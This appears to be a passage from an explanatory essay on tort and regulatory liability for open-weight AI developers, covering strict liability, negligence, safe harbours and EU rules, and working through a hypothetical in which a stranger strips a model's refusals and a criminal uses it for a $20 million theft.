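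Victims may have trouble proving what went wrong inside an AI lab. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability law. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence. He also proposes extending the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries. The doctrine fits unaltered models best, because if a third party has retrained a model to obey criminals, its obedience is weak evidence that the original developer was careless.

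Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and the victim does not have to prove fault. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, including by taking precautions no court would think to require. But an open-weight developer cannot limit how many people use its model or charge them for the risk. It would pay for harms from releasing the weights while most of the benefits went to other people, so it might withhold models that would do much more good than harm.

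*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model might therefore escape strict liability where a company that gives one away to promote its paid services would not.

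### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from a particular kind of liability if they meet set conditions. For example, an early draft of California's SB 813 would have presumed in injury lawsuits that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Such a rule rewards developers for testing and gives them some certainty, but victims would be worse off if the certification standard were weak.

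The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan also proposes a "safe harbor", but from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Just Security reports that this law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security threats. The plan would give companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated releases of open weights. The institute's *New Policy Memo* attributes the plan to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

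The evaluation could make developers more careful before release. A fixed schedule might undermine this, because a laboratory close to its deadline would want the evaluators to finish quickly and approve the model. The plan would need to let evaluators delay a release without the laboratory losing its protection. As described, the plan does not shield anyone from a claim by an injured person.

### A stripped model and a $20 million theft

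Suppose a firm publishes the weights of a capable model with an honest warning that people can remove its refusals. A stranger removes them and posts the altered copy online. A criminal then uses that copy to break into a payroll company and steal $20 million.

| Rule | Would the firm have to pay the payroll company? |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Only if it published without reasonable care and this caused the theft |
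| Strict liability | Probably, if a court accepts that the release caused the theft |
| Safe harbour for injury claims | Probably not, if the firm met the conditions |
| Manhattan Institute's antitrust plan | No effect on the claim |
| SB 1047 | No, since $20 million is far below its threshold for a critical harm |
| EU modifier rule | No, since it assigns regulatory duties and not compensation |

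The criminal is responsible under any of these rules, but the police may never identify them. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators and prosecutors should concentrate on conduct instead of code, and the conduct here is theft. The stranger, who deliberately made the model more useful to criminals, is also a plausible defendant but may be just as hard to find. If the firm used a permissive licence, the stranger did not breach it. The hosting site has the weakest defence if it ignored a warning about this copy, though American law broadly protects websites from claims over what users post. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers weights.

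The remaining possible defendant is the firm, which the payroll company can easily find. The firm's warning helps an honest business choose a model, but the payroll company never saw it. In a negligence case, the warning might even hurt the firm, because it shows that the firm foresaw what the stranger would do. A court should not put a firm in a worse position for having given a warning. It could instead ask what any competent developer would have foreseen, and by 2026 every competent developer knows that people can remove a model's refusals.

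The case would then depend on what the firm did before it published the weights. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. The firm would have a good defence if it had tested an altered version of the model and found that this version could not carry out attacks of this kind. Its defence would be much weaker if it had tested only the version that refuses, or had found the danger and published anyway.

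The payroll company would still have to prove that the release caused its loss. Marginal risk matters legally here, because the firm's release made no difference to the theft if the criminal could have done the same with an older public model. The firm could also argue that the criminal's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the release and the loss. That argument is weaker when criminal misuse is the danger that should have made the firm more careful.

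Negligence seems the fairest of these rules for open weights, because the firm's liability depends on its tests and its decision to publish, which it controlled. But if the firm was careful and nobody finds the stranger or the thief, the payroll company bears the loss unless it has insurance.
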